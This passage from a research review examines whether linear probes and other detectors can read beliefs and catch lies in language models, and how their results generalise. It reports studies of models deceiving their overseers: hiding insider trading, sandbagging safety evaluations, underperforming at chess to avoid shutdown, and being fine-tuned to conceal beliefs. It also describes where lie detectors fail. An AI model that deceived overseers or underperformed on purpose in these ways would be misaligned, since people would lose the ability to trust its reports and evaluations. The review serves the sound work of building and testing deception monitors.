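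Coherence requires a probe to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and the same answer to rewordings of a statement. The probe should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The 2023 probes clearly failed on negation. Training on both affirmative and negated statements largely fixes this for simple statements, but the evidence on rewording is still mixed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) argues that a probe with incoherent answers has failed to reveal a belief. Coherence alone isn't sufficient, though, as CCS showed.

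Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Transfer from numbers to Spanish vocabulary is evidence for it. A direction that reverses between subjects would be evidence against it, because Herrmann and Levinstein treat a reversed direction as a different decoding method. They saw weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's results, where the direction separating true from false statements could differ even between statements about cities and their negations. The failures in long conversations add to the doubt, although a better decoder might find a uniform representation that a single direction at one layer misses.

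The condition of use requires the model to rely on the state in the way that beliefs guide behaviour. This condition has the narrowest evidence, since Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed whether the model labelled a statement TRUE or FALSE, which is only one of the things a belief should affect. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If the model had been using that representation as a belief, it might now recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests lie detectors on models trained to hide their beliefs and concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

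## Do probes for lying work on kinds of lying they were not trained on?

Probes for lying sometimes work on kinds of lying they were not trained on, but a good score on one kind is a poor predictor of the score on another. One probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 1.00 when the model misled users about itself, but 0.12, far worse than guessing, when the model falsely denied knowing something.

### Why lies are hard to collect

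A table of cities is enough to label "Paris is in Japan" as false, but it can't show that a model is lying, because the model may be mistaken. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, and whether it is deceptive also depends on what the model is trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

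AI assistants have rarely deceived anyone without encouragement, so researchers have to produce the examples. They can tell a model to lie, give it a role with a reason to lie, or fine-tune it to lie about one subject. They can also write a lie and insert it as the model's reply. On-policy data are responses that the model produced by itself in the situation of interest, and off-policy data are responses that researchers wrote or forced on it. The activations for an off-policy lie reflect how the model processes words that it did not produce by itself.

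### Training on instructions to be dishonest

The best-known deception probe, from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), was trained on off-policy data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that each factual statement appears twice as the model's reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues drop the last five tokens of the reply, leaving a fragment such as "The blue whale is the". They then train a logistic regression to tell from the activations at each remaining token which instruction the model received.

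The reply has the same words under both labels, so a probe can't use the wording to tell them apart. But the training data contain no lie that the model chose to tell. A probe could succeed by detecting the instruction, or anything that goes with it, such as playing a shady character.

The tests were much more realistic than the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that makes an illegal trade on an insider tip, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets like these.

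Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. If 10 of a model's 10,000 responses were deceptive, a probe with the corrected figures would catch about 7 of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

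The probe also failed in ways unrelated to the threshold. It sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and it responded to scenarios that merely involved deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stressed that such probes were not yet robust enough to be a defence on their own. Natarajan and colleagues later found that a probe of this type flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

### Results by kind of lie

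*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compare the benchmark's main probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which reads layer 20 of 80, with one they trained the same way at layer 40. Both were trained on honest and dishonest instructions.

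| What the model does | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the user about itself, as instructed | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Misjudges simple statements, as instructed | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hides insider trading from its manager | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

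The probes did well at both layers on instructed lies, which most resemble their training data. On two other kinds of lie, they did well at one layer and badly at the other. Neither layer worked for every kind, so someone who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't rely on either.

Even the 0.94 in the last row overstates the probe's usefulness. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of responses to ordinary instructions, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies in that dataset.

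The scores of 0.94 and 0.12 may both reflect the wording of the responses more than whether they are lies. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, such as "I do not know the answer." Only 135 of the 2,000 honest responses are denials. A rule that calls every denial a lie and every other response honest therefore has an AUROC of 0.92 without reading any activations, and the opposite rule has an AUROC of 0.08.

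To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest responses that consisted of exactly that sentence. The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.78. Some directions chosen at random reached 0.73 on the same responses, probably because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions. The probe's score is therefore only weak evidence that it retained some information about whether the model knew the answer.

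In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found a similar reversal in Mistral Small 3.1. They added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the training data and tried five kinds of probe, including one that can use products of activation values. All five had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on the denials of hazardous knowledge, while a probe trained and tested within the denial dataset reached about 0.95. They conclude that the model represents a false denial under safety pressure in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. The wording of the denials is a simpler explanation, which they did not test.

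They also found that training on all three types of lie together did not give the best result on any of their four test datasets, although varied training data helped truth probes. But the experiment was small, and they did no significance tests.

The benchmark's remaining dataset has a different weakness. Its models were fine-tuned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt begins with a trigger. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists the triggers as a male first name, an afternoon or evening time, and a formal greeting. Al Zami and colleagues took transcripts from the Llama model trained on the greeting trigger and ran them through the original Llama, which had never learned to lie in response to it. One of their detectors did almost as well on the original model's activations (AUROC 0.937) as on the fine-tuned model's (0.943). A high score on this dataset can therefore come from detecting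 the trigger in the text.

### Does it matter who produced the lies?

One possible reason for the failures is off-policy training data. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, compared probes for eight behaviours, using responses that the model gave naturally, responses it gave because a prompt asked for the behaviour, and responses it did not write. Off-policy training harmed probes most for behaviours that depend on intent, such as strategic deception, and less for behaviours visible in the text, such as using lists. This makes sense, because a list looks the same whoever wrote it, but the model may have no intention to mislead when researchers insert a lie.

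Al Zami and colleagues found some direct evidence that a model's own lies make better training data. They trained a layer-40 probe on 3,285 of Llama's own lies and honest answers, which the UK AI Security Institute had collected. The probe averaged 0.88 over the five benchmark datasets that don't involve fine-tuned models, versus 0.78 for the probe trained on instructions. But the instruction data had only 550 examples and different content, so who produced the responses may not explain the whole gain.

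Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested the off-policy explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected on-policy lies in 12 settings. In one, a model chose a bad chess move after being told that it would be shut down for playing too well. In another, a model acting as a family's publicist denied a criminal conviction that it had confirmed when asked neutrally. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied in a transcript, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the other half.

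On the types of lying used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples, and more training did not bring performance on new types up to the level of the trained ones. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability also worked well on deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like.

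This is good evidence that on-policy data alone don't solve the problem. It does not show that off-policy data are harmless, because Hopkins and colleagues did not train matching detectors on off-policy versions of the same lies. They also used fine-tuned language models as detectors, not linear probes, and they say that methods based on internal representations might do better.

### Models trained to lie

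A monitor would be most valuable for a model that acquired a goal in training and conceals it without being told to. To approximate this, Cooney fine-tuned 13 models from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. One of them believes that its user is female. When it translates a sentence about the user into French, it chooses feminine word forms and gives the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender and should deny knowing it, then does so. This reasoning makes the model's belief fairly clear.

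Cooney tested two activation probes, one of the Goldowsky-Dill type and a new one trained on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" Cooney also tested a detector that used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and a language model that read the reasoning. When prompts told the original Qwen models to lie, the three detectors that did not read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the new probe fell to 0.65 and the other two fell to about 0.5, which is chance level.

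The detector that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. That trend is encouraging, but the results for models trained to lie suggest that it may not hold for the lies that matter most for safety.

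### Is there one signal for lying, or many?

Perhaps no single probe works because models have no single representation of deception, as Natarajan and colleagues argue. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other factors explained more than 3%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

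| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on separate data | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| The best of the 16 types for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because picking the best of 16 probes on the test data inflates the score, just as picking the best layer does. A real user also wouldn't have the labels needed to choose. Some of the gain is real, though. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice.

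They also generated test data for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the three best probes for only 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. For some types, such as evasion and forgery, many of the other probes did well too. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly detect an intention to deceive that many types share.

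If there is such a shared signal, a probe may miss it in ordinary training because something else in the training data is easier to detect. von Klinski and colleagues found that obedience is a good candidate for this easier signal. Assistants learn to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule. They reversed this relationship by asking, for example, for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then comparing "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the published probes they tested had AUROCs below 0.4, meaning they usually rated the correct answers as more likely to be lies than the wrong ones. The exception scored 0.96, but it gave inverted results on two of the four other tests.

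A similar problem may explain one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, in which the model acts as a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, possibly because the truth conflicted with the role.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that obeying an instruction no longer went with telling the truth. They tested it on correct and false answers given under the same prompt, which told the model to play a character with false beliefs. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B, while the Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe had 0.44. The older probe's failure therefore did not mean that the information was missing. But the new probe detects statements that contradict what the assistant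 normally says, which may not be the same as detecting an intention to deceive.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked in an ordinary training set for a signal that would transfer to other kinds of lying. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations in role-play scenarios and computed 100 principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They trained probes on only some of these components.

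| Components used in training | AUROC, insider trading | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (full activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model, without test labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row shows that about 14 well-chosen components are enough for a role-play probe to work on the other kinds of deception. This result is again an upper bound, because the components were chosen using labels from the test datasets. For the middle row, a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component and judged how well the contrast would generalise. This method closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Only five components were useful for more than one test dataset, which is evidence against a single signal for deception.

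*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) used role-play to find directions for its probes. Llama 3.2 3B answered the same questions while playing each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The researchers averaged the activations for each character and trained probes using only the main directions along which these averages differed. These probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of deception datasets, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

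Results were mixed on larger models. On Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that the three-direction method transferred worse than ordinary probes, with an average AUROC of 0.64 against 0.73. The plain difference between deceptive and honest characters did better, reaching 0.92 after they added ten characters who deny knowledge or are candid about it. On Qwen 2.5 72B, however, the same method scored 0.45, while ordinary probes scored 0.56.

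Two comparisons weaken the 0.92 as evidence for a shared signal. If we leave out the dataset of denied hazardous knowledge, a direction derived from flatterers and blunt critics, with no deceptive characters, did slightly better (0.94). An ordinary probe trained on all the other datasets together did equally well (0.92). So Llama has directions that rank many kinds of lie above honest answers fairly well, and a probe trained on sufficiently varied data can find one, but such a direction may represent something like eagerness to please. The direction from deceptive and honest characters also caught only 47% of lies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers.

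### Are the labelled lies really lies?

All of these scores depend on the test labels being correct. Smith and colleagues doubt that they are, for three reasons. A model may say something false by reflex, without trying to mislead anyone. It may be playing a role. Or the prompt may have changed what it believes, in which case its answer is sincere.

The insider-trading prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot called Alpha, so the model may treat the scenario as fiction, with no real manager to deceive. Given a prompt about a secret agent who has to reassure the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with stage directions about its posture and calm face. When Smith and colleagues asked models about prompts from the same benchmark, most of the models rated them much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

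Another example comes from an early version of the *Liars' Bench* dataset of wrong answers to hazardous questions. The prompt said that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would not have added the explanation. *Liars' Bench* has since revised this dataset, but Cooney still found errors in its labels.

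Prompts that give a model a new identity may change its beliefs. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say that it wasn't. But when they gave it fictional roles, it almost always dropped them once they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini really believes that it is Qwen, a perfect lie detector should not flag its claim to be Qwen, and a probe that does is detecting something other than lying.

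A model fine-tuned to hide something may still not be lying. Cooney examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained this way and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For example, a model trained to deny knowing a user's gender may have learned to give that answer without believing that it knows the gender.

Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. To see how much errors of this size could matter, suppose that a quarter of the responses labelled as lies are actually honest. A perfect lie detector would rank them no higher than other honest responses, so its AUROC would be

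0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

Random errors like these pull a good detector's AUROC towards 0.5, so they could hide how good it is. They can't produce an AUROC of 0.12, which requires a systematic cause, such as the wording of the denials.

*Liars' Bench* avoids part of the problem by testing only whether the model says something it believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, but it still requires knowing what the model believes while it is under pressure to lie. They think the clearest evidence of deception is written reasoning in which the model states its plan to deceive. But labels based on such reasoning count deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, so a high score on them can't show that a probe would catch those cases.

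## Which generalisation tests support which claims?

A generalisation test can rule out a rival explanation of a probe's accuracy only if the new data change what that explanation depends on. Suppose a sentiment probe relies on review length because long reviews in its training data tend to be negative. Testing it on reviews of other films won't expose this if long reviews of those films are negative too, but testing it on reviews of equal length will. It helps to write down what else the probe could be detecting before choosing a test.

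The table lists nine tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, using the sentiment probe as the example.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Rival explanation that a pass removes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items | The individual reviews | Source, films, topic, style | The probe memorised its training reviews | Recoverable on this dataset |
| New entities | The films and actors | Source, topic, style | The probe learned which films people like | Recoverable on this dataset |
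| New wording | The phrasing | Films and opinions | The probe looks for particular words or sentence patterns | Recoverable on reworded text |
| New topics | Films become restaurants or phones | How people write and rate reviews | The probe relies on film vocabulary | Recoverable on other data |
| Cue and label made independent | How often a cue, such as an exclamation mark, goes with praise | Source and topic | The probe detects that cue | Distinct from that cue |
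| Minimal pairs | Only the opinion | The rest of the text | The probe detects length, topic or anything else the two versions share | Distinct from many correlates at once |
| New ways of producing the property | Open praise becomes understatement or sarcasm | The definition of the label | The probe detects one way of expressing an opinion | Recoverable on other data, and distinct from the usual signs |
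| Natural data | Everything that researchers normally control | The definition of the label | The probe detects a by-product of how researchers built the dataset | Recoverable where people will use it |
| Other checkpoints | The model's weights | Texts and labels | The result is a quirk of one training run | Extends the other claims to more models |

The order is only rough, because the tests support different claims. Natural data reintroduce features that correlate with the opinion, so if enthusiastic reviewers use more exclamation marks, a probe that counts exclamation marks will pass. Natural data are therefore the best test of whether a probe will be useful, but minimal pairs are better evidence that it detects the opinion. None of the nine tests shows that the model uses the information.

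Making a cue independent of the label often requires collecting cases where the two conflict. For example, a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct may only detect whether the model judges the answer to be correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) therefore tests such probes on answers where the model's judgement is wrong, in a different subject from the one used for training.

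Comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair is easier than judging a sentence by itself, because the comparison cancels everything they share. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reports that Gemma 2 9B assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in 86% of Dutch pairs, but that using these probabilities to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across the whole set gave an AUROC of only 0.63. A study that uses pairs should report both figures.

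The right test of whether a claim extends to another checkpoint depends on how the two models are related. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to represent the same property along the same direction. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe for correct answers trained on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.59 on GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium itself. Transfer from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 was at chance. The appropriate test for such models is therefore to train a new probe on the second model and check whether it passes and fails the same tests as the first.

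The pattern of generalisation can change even between versions of one model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

### A test that changes the wrong thing

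*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on a model's lies about one subject would detect its lies about another. The model was Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the subjects were geography, science and history, with 12 facts each. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six transfers between subjects.

Every lie came from the same role-play prompt, which began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A search for the words "fiction game" would therefore also have had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six transfers. The test changed the subject but kept this difference between the prompts, so it cannot rule out that the probe learned the template, as Nyoma acknowledges.

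In a later experiment in the same paper, Nyoma changed the prompt, training probes on role-play lies and testing them on lies told in a bluffing game, and vice versa. The mean AUROC was 0.873 when both kinds of lie came from the same family of models, and 0.821 when they came from different families. These figures are better evidence than the earlier perfect scores, because searching for "fiction game" would no longer separate lies from honest answers.

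These tests still leave some doubt, because the prompts in both formats ask for a falsehood. Prompt length may matter too. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the role-play prompts, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3, a Microsoft model, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma suspects that the padding itself disturbed Phi-3, but has not settled the question.

### Better tests, with lower scores

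Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, fitted difference-of-means probes to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. Such a probe might detect only one kind of error, or it might detect that a sentence is improbable or that its meaning is odd. Li and Kim tested each of these explanations separately.

One study tested whether probes for grammatical errors were specific to one kind of error. It used 40 sets of English sentence pairs, each built around a single grammatical contrast, such as subject-verb agreement. It fitted a probe to each set and tested it on all 40. Accuracy was higher when the training and test sets concerned the same grammatical phenomenon, by an average of 6.64% at the final token and 14.0% at the word where the error becomes clear. The probes had therefore learned something specific to each phenomenon. But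 leaving out the same-phenomenon tests reduced the share of successful probes at the final token by only about 2%, so they had also learned something general. As expected, the probes detected no error at the word just before it, where both sentences are still grammatical.

To check whether their probes were detecting probability rather than grammaticality, Li and Kim fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected only probability would have learned to label improbable sentences as grammatical, and so would have scored below chance on ordinary sentences. Average accuracy fell by no more than 3.19 percentage points in any model. To check whether the probes were detecting odd meaning, they tested them on sentences whose verbs had the wrong kind of subject or object, every one of them nonsense. Accuracy was on average only 1.06 points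 lower than on sensible sentences.

English probes were also tested on five other languages, using the five models with the strongest results. In the Llama models, they succeeded almost as often as probes fitted on the test language, but in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B they succeeded much less often. Any claim that languages share a grammar direction therefore has to be limited to specific models.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality* tested probes on different kinds of errors from those in their training data. The probes were trained on 50,000 sentences and copies damaged by randomly inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The test sentences came from linguists' collections of grammatical and ungrammatical examples, where the errors are usually subtler. The probes still separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did. In six other languages, the English-trained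 probe for Gemma 2 9B had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.83, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for string probability.

The same paper also tests the probes on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one sentence describes something implausible. A good grammar probe should fail this test. The probes did worse on it than string probability did, which is evidence that they respond less to meaning. Such negative tests take little effort and should be more common.

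Li and Kim's grammar probes support a stronger claim than Nyoma's probe does, because their tests ruled out other explanations for the scores. This holds even though the successful English probes in Li and Kim's five best models were right only 66.6% of the time on average. Nyoma's probe never ranked a lie below an honest answer in the transfers between subjects.

### How to read a failed transfer

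A probe can do badly on new data for at least five reasons, several of which would not indicate a flaw in the model's representation.

| Cause | Old probe's AUROC on the new data | Fresh probe trained on the new data | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the wrong place | High | High | Reset the threshold on a few new examples, which should restore accuracy |
| The probe learned a correlate although a better signal was available | Low, or below 0.5 if the correlate reverses | High | Train on several other datasets together, which should improve transfer |
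| The model represents the property in several separate ways | Low | High | Train on several other datasets together, which should not help much |
| The label means something different | Low, often below 0.5 | High | Relabel a sample by the old definition |
| The new data hold less information | Lower | Also lower | Compare with the best score anyone could achieve |

The quickest check is AUROC, which a misplaced threshold doesn't affect. When a probe predicts a quantity, the equivalent problem is that the whole scale can be wrong. In a vision experiment in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes trained on images in one style had an R² of −58.8 on images in another. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.) The predictions still contained some of the information, but on the wrong scale. Their correlation with the true values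 was 0.381 in one direction of transfer and 0.533 in the other, compared with less than 0.1 for an untrained network, and rescaling them using half of the new images raised R² to 0.164 and 0.313.

If AUROC is also low, the next step is to train a fresh probe on the new data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated and correct answers. Fresh probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The labels were therefore easy to predict from the activations, and the old probes were using the wrong direction for HaluEval. But 0.99 is an in-distribution score, so a surface cue peculiar to HaluEval could have produced it.

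Repeating the test at other layers is also useful, because high in-distribution accuracy may hide a failure to generalise. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes were already nearly perfect on affirmative statements at layer 4, but gave reversed answers on negated statements in early layers and transferred to them only in much later layers.

### Pooled training, with and without the new dataset

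A fresh probe can't tell us whether the old one missed a shared signal or whether the model has separate signals for the two datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on another helps to distinguish these. *The Confidence Manifold* compared probes trained only on TruthfulQA with probes trained on three datasets, always leaving out the one used for testing. Average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2 7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral 7B. The larger models therefore had a signal that worked on several datasets, and TruthfulQA alone had not been enough to find it. For GPT-2 the gain was negligible, from 0.500 to 0.503. (GPT-2 is both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the reason for the difference is unclear.)

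Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B that transferred well between five kinds of truth, such as truth by definition and truth within a work of fiction, but failed on sycophantic lies. When they trained a single probe on all the datasets, it did well on all of them. They conclude that the model has a general truth direction that the narrower probes missed.

That conclusion goes a little further than the pooled result allows, because the training data included every kind of example in the test. Suppose that plain falsehoods change only the first activation value and sycophantic lies change only the second. A probe trained on one kind would miss the other, but a probe trained on both could learn the direction (1, 1) and detect both, although the model has no common signal for them. It would fail on another kind of lie that changed only a third value. Testing for this requires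 evaluating the probe on a dataset left out of its training pool.

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions specific to one kind of truth. After they removed four general directions from the activations, probes trained on a single kind still worked on that kind, but their accuracy fell towards chance on the others. This suggests that broad and narrow directions coexist, so a probe may fail to transfer even when the model has a broad direction.

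### Comparing probe directions

Another way to look for separate representations is to compare the directions of two probes. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats all activation values equally. But activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights on the latter barely affect its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine:

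cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the two activation values are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, so the probes' scores are strongly correlated.

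Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between two probes predicted the transfer AUROC almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine was a much weaker predictor (R² = 0.56). The first result is not very surprising, because one probe in each pair was trained on the test domain and classified it nearly perfectly, so agreeing with that probe is almost the same as agreeing with the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is still useful for checking whether two probes detect different things.

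*The Confidence Manifold* reports an ordinary cosine of only 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions and treats them as essentially orthogonal. The transfer result casts doubt on that reading. If the two probes' scores had been unrelated, the transfer AUROC should have been near 0.5. It was 0.18, which means that the transferred probe's scores were related to the labels, but in reverse.

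### When the label or the data have changed

A probe may also appear to fail because the labels in the new dataset mean something different from the labels it was trained on. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the dataset counts true statements as lies. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. We would expect a score below 0.5 if the probe had partly learned to call true statements lies, as its labels required. Changing the probe would not settle which definition of lying is right, so the researcher has to read some examples and decide which definition the claim is about.

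Finally, the new data may contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies. The models had to infer how much the true effect varied between studies, because this determines how much weight each study should get. A probe for the total weight had an R² of 0.64 on ordinary data and 0.40 on data where random error hid most of this variation.

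Because Garg had generated the data, he could calculate the best R² that anyone could get from the full input (the ceiling) and from the studies' error sizes alone (the floor). The probe's share of the distance between them is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The probe achieved (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78 of the possible gain over the baseline on ordinary data, and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82 on the noisier data. The fall from 0.64 to 0.40 therefore reflected the data and not a worse representation. Nobody knows the ceiling for real text, but agreement between human raters gives some idea of it. If people disagree about the sentiment of a fifth of the new reviews, we shouldn't expect a probe to get 95% right.

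### Five datasets are five observations

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train a probe on all the datasets but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each dataset. This is usually meant to predict how well the probe will do on an untested source. For that purpose, each held-out dataset is one observation, however many items it contains.

Suppose five held-out datasets give AUROCs of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.70 and 0.60. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 0.62 to 1.00. Having 10,000 items per dataset instead of 200 would make each score more precise but would hardly narrow this interval. Similarly, if one probe beats another on all five datasets, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2/32 ≈ 0.06.

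Fomin's study of malicious prompts shows how misleading a count of items can be. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B labelled 81.8% of 105,034 held-out prompts correctly. Treating the prompts as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. But accuracy on the 17 held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16 points. Treating the datasets as the observations gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 89% for the mean. For the accuracy on one more dataset of the same general kind, the range is about 45% to 100%. (Even these intervals are approximate, since the 17 probes share most of their training data.)

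Datasets should count separately only if they are reasonably independent. Fomin merged two collections that used identical system prompts, which reduced the number of datasets from 18 to 17. Results for one model also may not hold for another. The probes flagged 98.9% of the attacks in one collection when tested on Llama 3.1 8B, but none of them when tested on Qwen 3.5 2B.

The held-out dataset must play no part in choosing the probe's layer, penalty or threshold. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which detects harmful behaviour by AI agents on six benchmarks, meets this requirement by choosing the settings for each held-out benchmark using only the other five, leaving out each of them in turn.

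### How probes and word counts did on reasoning traces

A probe that generalises to new data may still have found only what is in the text. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for checking this, all about the reasoning that models write before answering. Each task has in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. One task is to determine whether the model is about to stop reasoning. Another is to determine whether the model agreed with the user only because the user had stated a preference.

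The researchers compared several kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning, and with a classifier that used only weighted word counts. For the seven main tasks, the score was the share of positive examples classified correctly times the share of negative examples classified correctly, so random guessing scores 0.25 at best. They set each threshold before the out-of-distribution test and did not adjust it afterwards.

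On average, the probes and the word-count classifier did better than GPT-5.2 out of distribution. The word-count classifier and the attention probe, which can give tokens different weights, were clearly above chance. Ivanova and colleagues caution that seven tasks are a sample of only seven. A later version of the work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, found that no method was best overall and that in-distribution results often reflected shortcuts in the dataset.

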